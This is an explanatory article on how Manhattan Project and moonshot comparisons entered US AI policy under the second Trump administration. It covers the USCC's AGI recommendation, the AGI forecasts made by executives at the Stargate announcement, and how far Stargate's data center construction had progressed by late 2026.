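# Manhattan Project and moonshot rhetoric for AI in the second Trump administration

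## The Manhattan Project, Apollo and their arrival in AI policy

Since January 2025, the second Trump administration has talked about artificial intelligence (AI) in terms Americans usually reserve for their largest national undertakings. Most of the vocabulary comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon. Apollo is the source of the term "moonshot" in the sense of a large public effort towards one ambitious goal by a stated date.

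On January 21, 2025, company leaders stood beside President Donald Trump to announce Stargate, an AI data center venture, and spoke of AI with human-level abilities. The Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories and grew out of the Manhattan Project, has called the AI race a second Manhattan Project. On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led program to speed up science with AI.

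People who compare AI efforts to the Manhattan Project or Apollo sometimes mean that extraordinary AI is close, but often it is hard to tell whether they do. The two programs help show why, since both were rushed, but for rather different reasons.

### The two programs

The Manhattan Project began with a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. In it Albert Einstein, with the help of the physicist Leo Szilard, warned that a chain reaction in uranium could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that German physicists were working on uranium. Roosevelt reacted cautiously. Nobody yet knew whether a bomb was possible, or whether one could be ready in time to affect the war, according to Fehner and Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2012). The government's first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000.

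In 1941, a British forecast of when an atomic bomb could be ready changed American officials' minds. That May, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told Vannevar Bush, who led the government's defense research, that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. Bush had hoped for something more useful. In July he saw a draft from a British group, the MAUD Committee, whose members thought that ten kilograms of purified uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) treats the British draft as the turning point in the American effort. The first bomb exploded in July 1945, closer to the American committee's forecast than to the British one.

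Roosevelt sent back his approval in January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, in a handwritten note and told Bush to keep the papers in his own safe. Bush answered directly to the President, and a group of five, including the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff, set broad policy. The Army Corps of Engineers then took over under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. The project's only real deadline was the end of the war, and Groves pursued two routes to a bomb at once because he could not know which would work. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people, and the public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945.

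The Manhattan Project's leaders firmly believed for most of the war that they were racing Germany, according to OSTI's *Atomic Rivals and the ALSOS Mission*, a history from DOE's technical information office, but the German program never came close to a usable weapon. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains that German officials had judged before 1943 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, and that they never turned their research into a large industrial program. In November 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found documents that confirmed that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the Americans went on to finish theirs. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the investigators' scientific chief, Samuel Goudsmit, as saying that the discovery came eight months before the first American test.

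Apollo had a public goal from the start. On May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely "before this decade is out". The Soviet Union, the rival, had put the first human in space six weeks earlier. Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States had a strong chance of winning. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, he consulted Vice President Lyndon Johnson and NASA administrator James Webb before choosing a lunar landing, where the country potentially had a lead. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the program openly. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon on July 20, 1969, within Kennedy's deadline.

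Kennedy's date was a target, whereas the British physicists on the MAUD Committee were estimating how soon a weapon could exist. Kennedy told Congress roughly what it would cost to meet his target and said that if the country meant to go only half way, it would be better not to go at all. A year mentioned in a speech about AI can be either a target or a forecast, and a listener who mistakes a target for a forecast will misunderstand what the speaker expects.

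### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field.

Speakers define AGI differently. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, uses the term for technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used a narrower threshold, models that can do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and found it strikingly plausible that they would exist by 2027. A model could meet that threshold and still do other knowledge work, such as accounting, poorly. Aschenbrenner focused on AI research because he expected machines that can do it to build superintelligence soon afterwards.

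### How the comparison reached Washington

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a Manhattan Project for superintelligence might work, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider public in June 2024.

In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, Aschenbrenner (2024) extrapolates from past AI progress, which he measures in factors of ten. He estimates that the computing power that goes into leading models grows by about half a factor of ten a year, or roughly threefold, and that algorithms improve at about the same rate. Together these give a tenfold gain each year, and a ten-thousandfold gain over the four years from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027. He also expects gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out work. He says the previous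 four years took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-schooler (GPT-4), and that another jump of that size would bring AGI. Hundreds of millions of copies could then work on AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, leading to superintelligence by the end of the decade.

In *The Project*, the fourth part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He imagines the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture resembling the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, while a few hundred researchers move to a secure site and Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power. By his estimate, spending on the Manhattan Project and on Apollo each peaked at 0.4 percent of US output, a figure that The New Atlantis' *Gaining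 Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats. He thinks private companies cannot keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should hold what amounts to a decisive weapon. He wants less secrecy than the wartime project had, at least towards Congress, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, which is only half right, since he also argues that the project is the only sane option and that an earlier start would be better. But his whole argument does depend on his forecast. In his account of 1939 to 1941, officials dawdled while the bomb looked remote and acted once most scientists thought it was near. He expects the same sequence with AGI. If AGI were not expected until 2045, Washington would have no reason to act in 2027.

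Critics attacked two parts of Aschenbrenner's argument. Kannegieter disputed the forecast that AGI is imminent, arguing that it rests on assumptions that need much more scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* disputes the analogy. A bomb is one product, and a government can keep it secret by controlling the industry that makes it. AGI might be more like "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of businesses combine with their own tools and infrastructure. In that case, it is unclear which hard step a government could stop a rival from reproducing. The second objection seems more interesting here, because a reader could accept all of Aschenbrenner's dates and still think the Manhattan Project is the wrong model.

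In July 2024 allies of Trump, then a candidate, were drafting an executive order that would launch a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024), which drew on a copy of the draft, reported that it also called for an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and for "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI". An unnamed source said that staff of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft. The institute said that the document was not its official position, and the campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only Trump and his authorized staff could announce policy.

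The Post's account doesn't mention AGI or a date. The original Manhattan Project had a single goal, whereas the series of Manhattan Projects for military technology that the Post described is closer to a defense spending program. The Post noted that contractors such as Anduril, Palantir and Scale stood to benefit.

Four months later, the comparison reached Congress in a proposal about AGI. On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a 12-member body that Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, sent lawmakers its annual report, which its members had approved unanimously. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission recommended giving the executive branch broad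 multiyear contracting authority, with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also recommended that the Secretary of Defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

The Commission based its recommendation on competition with China. Its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) argues that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power. The Commission found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models, with China advancing fast. The recommendation gives no year for AGI, though forecasts existed. *Artificial Intelligence*, by the Washington policy group SCSP, says AGI might arrive "as soon as 2025-2027".

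The evidence that China was racing towards AGI was thin. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report the day it came out and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States pursue it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Lovely is careful not to claim that China is not racing. The Commission also puts some of what it learns from briefings into a classified annex, so the public report may not give all of its reasons.

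Two commissioners explained their reasoning further in February 2025, in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken, who had put the idea to his colleagues, said that AGI seemed to be where everyone was headed and that the United States had to get there first. He had told them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they thought. He was arguing for acting without knowing how advanced China was, much as the bomb's builders had done with Germany. Kuiken also described both historical programs as contracts with industry, and he expected an AGI program to work the same way.

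### Three questions, and four reasons to hurry

Three questions make statements like these easier to compare: what does the speaker say AI will be able to do, by when, and what action does the speaker want?

The Commission's recommendation clearly answers only the third question. On abilities, the commissioners name AGI as the goal and define it as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". They then add that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first threshold is a demanding version of AGI, and the second is superintelligence. Lovely pointed out that, as written, it is unclear what achieving the goal would mean. The Commission has nonetheless kept its definition, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from March, cites it again.

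"Racing" means America reaching AGI before China, but it sets no date. The commissioners presumably thought AGI could be reached soon enough for multiyear contracts to help, since nobody races towards something a century away. That could mean five years or fifteen.

The action specifies that Congress would provide a program, contracting powers and a priority rating. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that it does not include a budget.

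So the Commission could ask for a wartime effort without predicting when AGI would come. People hurry for at least four reasons, and only the first is a forecast.

The first argument is imminence, the claim that the technology is nearly here and so the time to act is now. Aschenbrenner argued this way, and the MAUD Committee's two-year estimate for a bomb helped persuade Bush to act for the same reason. Anyone who makes this argument has to give at least a rough date, which others can check later.

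Rivalry requires much less, only that a government believes an opponent might get there first, however distant the goal is. That belief can be wrong, as it was about Germany. Lovely gives another example, the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

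High stakes can also justify a large program. Einstein's letter raised the possibility that a single bomb could destroy an entire port, but gave no date. If a weapon would decide a war, a one-in-ten chance that somebody builds it within a decade may be reason enough to start a program, and officials can consistently fund it while expecting it to fail.

Long construction times are the least dramatic reason and probably the easiest to mistake for a prediction. If a power plant takes six years to build and a country wants it running in eight, the country has two years to decide, whatever AI can do today. Aschenbrenner described companies scrambling for every power contract and voltage transformer they could get, and Helberg talked about infrastructure bottlenecks and lighter rules for data centers when he promoted the Commission's proposal. Someone who argues from construction times does expect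 demand for computing to keep growing, but demand can grow a great deal without AGI, since ordinary chatbots use electricity too.

Most speakers mix these reasons, and Aschenbrenner used all four. A rough way to separate them is to ask how much of a speaker's request would still make sense if the speaker learned that AGI was 30 years away. Aschenbrenner's timetable would no longer hold. The Commission would have somewhat less reason to hurry, though Kuiken could still say that China might surprise everyone. The July 2024 draft order, as the Post described it, would need no changes.

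## What was said about AGI at the Stargate announcement

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office. Three executives spoke after him: Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle; Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank; and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The term AGI appears twice in the official transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), which also covers a long question session. Son used the term first, then Altman, and Trump did not use it.

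### The four speakers

Trump described Stargate as a building project. He said the new American company would invest at least $500 billion in AI infrastructure and create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately". He dwelt on the size of the data centers, recalling his years in real estate, and said he wanted to keep the technology in the United States because China and others were competing for it. He promised to use emergency declarations to help the project, "because we have an emergency".

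Trump was talking about construction and electricity, though that phrase alone might suggest that something momentous was about to happen in AI. He immediately added that the companies needed a great deal of power and that he would let them generate it at their own sites. Two days later, he explained the idea again in a video address to the World Economic Forum in Davos. NBC Philadelphia (2025) reported that he would use an emergency declaration to approve power plants for AI without years of waiting, and that the plants could burn any fuel, including coal. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), he told the audience that the country needed to double its energy for AI to be as big as he wanted, "because it's very competitive". These arguments are based on construction times and rivalry, and someone could accept them without any view on how capable AI will become.

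The closest Trump came to a claim about AI's capabilities was a remark that Stargate would lead to "something that could be the biggest of all". He might have meant superintelligence, an industry, or just a very large investment, and he gave no date. He spoke at length about action but said very little about abilities or timing.

Ellison first said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were under construction in Abilene, Texas, and that there would eventually be 20. He also thought AI could use electronic health records to show a doctor on a remote reservation how a specialist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, would treat the same patient. Later he returned to the lectern and said AI would examine a blood sample for tumor fragments and identify the cancers that seriously threaten the patient. A laboratory could then sequence the tumor's genes and design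 a vaccine for that patient, which robots could make in about 48 hours.

The 48 hours is the time it would take to produce a vaccine once such a system exists. Ellison said Oracle was working on the system but gave no year for when it would exist. The idea doesn't obviously depend on AGI, since software that was excellent at reading blood tests and designing vaccines but could do nothing else might be enough.

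Son talked mostly about money. In December he had promised Trump $100 billion, and Trump had told him to go for $200 billion. Son said he had now come back with $500 billion. SoftBank and its partners would start to deploy $100 billion immediately and aim to reach the full sum in four years, within Trump's term. Near the end he said, "I think AGI is coming very, very soon." He added that AGI was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never imagined they could solve.

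Son's prediction that AGI would arrive "very, very soon" was by far the strongest capability claim of the afternoon, and he was the only speaker to say anything about when it would arrive. He gave no date and didn't define AGI. He used the forecast to explain why the investment was worthwhile, and didn't ask Trump for anything.

Altman said he didn't have much to add, but he called Stargate "the most important project of this era" and credited Trump with making it possible "for AGI to get built here", along with hundreds of thousands of jobs and a new industry. He cited Son but did not repeat Son's timing, and he emphasized where AGI would be built. He also shared a practical policy interest with Trump. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Stargate AI-1* quotes him as saying he deeply agreed with the President about how difficult it had become to build power plants and data centers in the United States.

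Trump responded that he had heard "so many positive things" about what AI would do for medical research, and asked how it would help against cancer and other diseases. Altman replied that as the technology progressed, "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", again without giving a date. Ellison then described the cancer vaccine. Within a few minutes the discussion had moved from superintelligence to blood tests, and nobody mentioned AGI again.

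Samuel Hammond, one of the commentators Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that Trump thinks of superintelligence as just a way to cure diseases. Mowshowitz thought Trump was selling the project and that medicine was a sensible way to sell it. The second reading seems more likely on this evidence, since Trump phrased his question to invite good news, but a single question can't establish what he privately expected.

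### The rest of the transcript

Before taking questions, Trump said that AI "seems to be very hot" and that a lot of smart people were looking at it. He said the money would normally have gone to other countries, particularly China. Reporters then asked about pardons, tariffs, TikTok, Ukraine and the letter Joe Biden had left in his desk. Asked about visas for skilled workers, Trump said the executives needed engineers "like nobody has ever needed engineers".

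Only one reporter asked about the data centers. Just before Trump left, the reporter asked whether he would rescind a Biden order that opened federal land to them. Biden had signed it a week before leaving office, to lease sites owned by the Defense and Energy departments for gigawatt-scale data centers and clean power plants, according to Just Security. Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours of his inauguration, but he said he would keep this one because it sounded like something he would like. He again cited competition for investment, saying that other countries wanted the companies too, so he would make things as easy for them as he could.

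Trump could have believed Son's forecast and still preferred to talk about buildings. In June 2025 Altman said of Trump, "I think he really gets it", according to The Star's *Takeaways from Hard Fork's interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025). Altman was referring to the geopolitical and economic importance of AI, which Trump could have understood whether he expected AGI by 2029 or had never thought much about it.

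Trump and Son spoke most about the investment. If AGI were 30 years away, Trump could have given the same speech, but Son would have had to cut three sentences and might have struggled to explain why anyone should spend $500 billion in four years.

### The companies' written statement

OpenAI and SoftBank wrote in a joint statement the same day, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025), that the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in infrastructure for OpenAI. Trump had said it "will invest" at least that much. The written wording is weaker, as Mowshowitz noticed at once, because people who intend to invest do not necessarily have the money.

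The companies listed American leadership in AI as Stargate's first benefit, followed by hundreds of thousands of jobs, economic gains for the whole world, re-industrialization and national security. They then said that SoftBank would be responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman, and that Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX would also contribute equity. They mentioned AGI only near the end, just before an invitation to firms that deal in land, power and construction. They said they looked forward to developing AI, "and in particular AGI", for the benefit of humanity, and called Stargate a critical step toward that goal.

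The written announcement gives no date for AGI and does not mention superintelligence. Perhaps its wording is more careful because investors and suppliers would read it closely, whereas Son was speaking off the cuff and in a celebratory mood.

Son's forecast also seems to conflict with the claim that Stargate is critical to reaching AGI. The four-year spending plan ran until about January 2029, so if AGI came as soon as Son predicted, the companies would finish much of Stargate after it had arrived. Both claims could be true if, for instance, the first sites were enough to develop AGI and the later ones ran it or helped build superintelligence. Nobody at the White House offered or asked for such an explanation.

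### Son's and Altman's own forecasts

Son had made several predictions by then, and their timelines kept getting shorter. CNN (2023) reported the first one with a timeline in October 2023. Robson's *AI 10,000-times smarter than humans will be here in a decade* (2024) covered another in June 2024, and Glide's *SoftBank’s Masa Son predicts AGI within a few years* (2024) covered a third that October. Son spoke again in Tokyo two weeks after the White House event, according to Axios' *OpenAI and SoftBank partner to push AGI and agents* (2025).

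| When Son spoke | When he expected AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Within 10 years | By late 2033 |
| June 2024 | In three to five years | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
| October 2024 | In two to three years | Late 2026 to late 2027 |
| January 21, 2025 | "Very, very soon" | None given |
| February 3, 2025 | Much sooner than two years | Well before February 2027 |

In 16 months, the outer limit of Son's forecast for AGI moved more than six years earlier. According to heise online's *Softbank CEO cooperates with OpenAI and believes in AGI soon*, he said in Tokyo that AGI would come sooner than in two or three years, which would put the limit slightly later. Some of the shift may be an honest reaction to progress, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in the meantime.

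Son's idea of AGI may have changed too. In October 2023 he described it as ten times more intelligent than all of humanity put together, which most people would call superintelligence. In October 2024, SoftBank (2024) quoted Junichi Miyakawa, the head of its Japanese telecoms business, using the same multiple for AGI and 10,000 times human intelligence for the stage after it. heise online suggested that Son's new optimism might rest on an understanding of the term borrowed from Altman. If so, his forecast became easier to meet as well as earlier, and the dates in the table aren't directly comparable.

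According to SoftBank (2025), the Tokyo event was for Japanese business customers, and Son said that executives from companies accounting for about half of Japan's GDP were in the room. He and Altman were there to launch "Cristal intelligence", a system of AI agents for large companies. Axios reported Son's prediction that AGI would first be deployed in big corporations in Japan. At the White House, the appeal had been that AGI would be built in America. Both could be true, but each audience was told that its own country would come first.

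Altman's forecasts were more cautious and more detailed. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is late 2032. In December, according to Time, he guessed that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". He guessed that the world would go on in mostly the same way, and that there would be a long stretch between AGI and superintelligence.

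At the start of January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He thought the first AI agents might join the workforce that year, and said the company was beginning to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence. In an interview with Bloomberg, he said AGI would probably be developed during Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

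OpenAI officially defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, but in the Bloomberg interview Altman called AGI a "very sloppy term" and admitted that he had no precise answer about how autonomous or expert the system must be. *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump’s time* (Keegan, 2025) reports his suggestion that if a company could take on an AI to do an excellent programmer's job remotely, many people would call that "AGI-ish". Such an AI would not meet OpenAI's own definition if it were poor at other work, and it would fall far short of Son's benchmark of tenfold humanity, so Altman and Son may have meant very different machines when Altman said "as Masa said" in front of Trump.

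The day before the announcement, Altman responded to online rumors that OpenAI had already built AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said the company had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and that he told fans to cut their expectations "100x". One social media user quoted by Mowshowitz mocked the contrast with what Altman's investor said on the Tuesday. Strictly speaking, Altman had not contradicted himself, since "not next month" and "probably by 2029" can both be right, and he left the timing to Son at the White House.

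Time cites a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, who collectively put the chance that AI could outperform humans at most tasks by 2027 at 10 percent. In Tokyo, Son treated as settled an outcome that these researchers thought unlikely, at least if he meant a comparable level of ability. Altman's "probably" within four years was also bold, but two of his competitors, Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, had gone further and said that AI might outsmart humans by 2026.

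### Musk's objection and other reactions

Musk, then a close adviser to Trump, attacked Stargate within hours. He wrote on X that the investors "don’t actually have the money", and then that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", which he said he had on good authority. Altman replied, "Wrong, as you surely know." He invited Musk to visit the first site and added that what was good for the country wasn't always best for Musk's companies. *President Trump shrugs off Elon Musk’s criticism of $500 billion Stargate plan* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) traces the quarrel to Musk's 2018 departure from OpenAI, which he had helped to found.

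Musk had an obvious motive, but it was fair to question whether the money existed. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank had only about $30 billion in cash earlier that year. That doesn't prove Musk right, since companies finance data centers with other people's money, and Semafor had observed in December that Son specialized in raising giant sums from others. A construction site in Texas shows only that somebody has paid for that site, not that the rest of the money exists. When asked on television whether it did, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said only that he was good for his $80 billion, the amount his company planned to spend on data centers that year.

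The White House defended the deal without mentioning AGI. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt told Fox News that China was very advanced in AI, that Stargate would create at least 100,000 jobs, and that Americans should take the President's and the executives' word for it. Mediaite's *Trump Spox Karoline Leavitt Rebuts Elon Musk On AI Deal* gives her answer in full. Trump, who was less emphatic, said on January 23 that Musk "hates one of the people in the deal". He added that the government was putting up nothing and that the investors were very rich, "so I hope they do", as The Express Tribune's *Trump dismisses Elon Musk’s criticism of stargate AI deal* (2025) reported.

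Musk disputed the financing but not the AGI forecast, which is unsurprising given his own predictions. Commentators paid more attention to the AGI talk. In *Stargate*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, Bailey (2025) took it seriously enough to ask in the headline whether superintelligence might arrive in four years. He compared Altman's "few thousand days" with the 1,460 days in four years, which if anything suggests a slower schedule than the headline's. He closed by hoping that Stargate would not turn out to be "vaporware".

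Mowshowitz took the talk even more seriously, and it alarmed him. He thinks companies are on course to build AI smarter than people with almost no margin for safety, and he found it absurd to advertise this as a source of jobs. Another commentator he quotes complained that reporters asked only one question about an "AGI Manhattan Project" after hearing it announced. Mowshowitz agreed that this was strange, though he rejected the Manhattan Project label. Some of Trump's supporters were angry too, but about Ellison's vaccine, because it would use mRNA, the technology behind the best-known Covid-19 vaccines.

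Others thought it sounded like salesmanship, or at best a promise too vague to assess. Goldman (2025) collected several of these reactions in the Fortune article *OpenAI's Stargate may be tech's biggest gamble ever*. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, had already called Stargate the second-worst AI investment in history, after self-driving cars. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that money was pouring into something "nebulously defined at best" while existing technology could help with present crises. Ethan Mollick, a management professor, asked people who expect AGI soon to describe what daily life would look like five or ten years later.

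Ghosh's complaint is the hardest to answer from the transcript. Marcus could turn out to be wrong about the investment, but no later event could prove Son's January 21 remarks right or wrong, because he gave no year or test. Altman's Bloomberg forecast does have an end date, but whether it has come true is a separate question from what he told Trump.

### What the White House setting added

The executives repeatedly gave Trump the credit. Son said they would not have decided to invest if Trump had lost the election, and Ellison called the project impossible without him. Yet Ellison also said, on the second day of Trump's presidency, that builders were already at work in Texas. RTÉ noted that the news site The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data center project, including a supercomputer called Stargate. It was unclear whether the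 new venture was an update of that project.

Trump's support still mattered. Mowshowitz thinks such a project needs demand, money and permission to build, and that permission had been missing. A president who promises quick approvals for power plants can provide it. He can also make fundraising easier, since investors may reasonably expect a venture launched at the White House to face fewer regulatory obstacles. Both would make the data centers more likely to be built, and the added computing power might bring AGI somewhat sooner.

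None of this is evidence that Son's or Altman's forecast was correct. Neither man cited a government assessment, and Trump didn't offer one. By contrast, Vannevar Bush could compare two committees' estimates for the atomic bomb, and neither committee stood to profit from it. The forecasts at the White House came from an investor and the head of the company he was investing in, at an event where everyone had reasons to be enthusiastic. Altman's view had already been public for two weeks, and repeating it at the White House added no evidence for it.

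Official ceremonies had misled people about investments before. In 2018 Trump broke ground on a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin for the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, which later scaled the plan back drastically. Son had helped broker the deal and attended the ceremony with Trump. Semafor recalled the episode in December 2024, when Son made his first $100 billion pledge.

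## What Stargate built and how fast

Son promised to start deploying $100 billion immediately and to reach $500 billion within four years, or by January 2029. By early December 2026, with almost half of that time gone, Stargate had one campus running, in Abilene, Texas, at a cost of about $31 billion. Six more sites were at stages ranging from cleared land to data halls nearly ready for chips. The joint venture that the executives announced at the White House seems to have built none of the seven sites.

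### The joint venture and the name

In early 2026 the news site The Information reported, citing three people involved, that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. The partners had been arguing about responsibilities and structure, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI then tried to build data centers by itself, but lenders would not back billion-dollar projects from a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model, so it went back to Oracle and SoftBank and dealt with each separately. All three companies declined to comment.

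OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, announced in July 2025, covers 4.5 gigawatts (4.5 billion watts) in several states. The industry usually measures large data centers by the power they can draw. If a site runs late or over budget, Oracle and OpenAI share the extra cost. Under a compromise with SoftBank over a site in Milam County, Texas, OpenAI controls the design and signs a long lease, while SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, develops and owns the project. Oladimeji (2026) reported in *SB Energy to Build and Operate OpenAI's 1.2GW Stargate Data Center* that OpenAI and SoftBank also agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy.

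This account rests on only three anonymous sources, but the planned ownership of the computing hardware fits it. Oracle is to own the hardware at five of the seven US sites and SoftBank at the other two, which leaves none for a joint company to own.

OpenAI answered its critics on April 29, 2026, in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. It said it had committed in January 2025 to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, had already passed that mark, and was "ahead of schedule". It added that financing models and partnership structures "may evolve".

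OpenAI's answer changes the promise in two ways. First, Stargate was a new company with a target in dollars in January 2025, but by April 2026 OpenAI was describing it as a "long-term effort" with a target in gigawatts, so any capacity that OpenAI rents in the United States could count. Second, capacity counts as secured once OpenAI has signed for it. Only about 0.3 GW was running at Abilene when OpenAI published its answer.

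Whether Stargate is "ahead of schedule" also depends on which target is used. The Decoder says OpenAI had wanted commitments for 10 GW from SoftBank and Oracle by the end of 2025, missed that goal, and then turned to Amazon, Google and others for computing power. OpenAI did not list the contracts behind its April figure, so it is hard to tell whether it met the old goal a few months late or counted different deals.

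### The seven sites

The best independent check comes from the research group Epoch AI, which surveyed the sites in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that April. Its researchers look for chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power a building can handle. The researchers then compare this estimate with permits and company disclosures, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains.

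The survey found seven sites with a combined planned capacity of more than 9 GW, close to New York City's peak demand. Epoch estimated that the finished sites could power the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025. The table combines the plans Epoch reported in April with later reports on progress.

| Site | Planned power (GW) | Latest reported state | Projected completion |
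|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Running; "nearly complete" in November 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | First chips due within weeks in November 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | Main buildings under construction; gas supply in doubt | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Framing and roofing on first building | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations in early 2026 | Late 2028 |
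| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations in early 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared in early 2026 | Unknown |

Epoch's survey counted four buildings at Abilene and put their running capacity at 0.6 GW, which was too high. Five days later, Oracle posted that 0.2 GW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Satellite images can show that a building is finished, but not whether its chips are switched on. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated in November, now dates the third and fourth buildings to late May.

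That page also gives the best record of how fast the work went. Crews were clearing land by the end of May 2024, before Trump's election, and the first building was running about 16 months later. On September 10, 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Epoch estimates that the last two started up around November 1, bringing the campus to 824 megawatts for computing equipment, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead. That date may be slightly early, since Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete" on November 20.

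Either way, the delay is small. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass 1 GW in July 2026, so the campus ran perhaps three or four months behind that forecast. Among the AI data centers Epoch knows of, Abilene is now the third-largest by power and the second-largest by computing capacity. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5 there, and Oracle says a later model, which it calls Astra-6, was also trained there.

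OpenAI had also planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW. In March 2026 it dropped the expansion, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site with the same builder, Crusoe. This was a setback for Stargate at Abilene, but Microsoft's move suggests there was still demand for the computing power.

The other sites have much less room for delay. Five of them are projected to be finished in the last quarter of 2028, just before the four years end. Some of these dates are rough. For Michigan, Epoch takes December 2027, when the local utility should supply full power, and adds a year for possible delay.

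Shackelford's first building may be running before August 2027, the date projected in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (July 2026). In its November statement, Oracle said the campus had all its permits and that the handover of its first racks of Nvidia chips was on track for the coming weeks. At Abilene, about three months passed between the first racks and a working building, and a similar pace would have Shackelford running by spring. The permits also matter because Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* reported a new moratorium on data center approvals in Texas.

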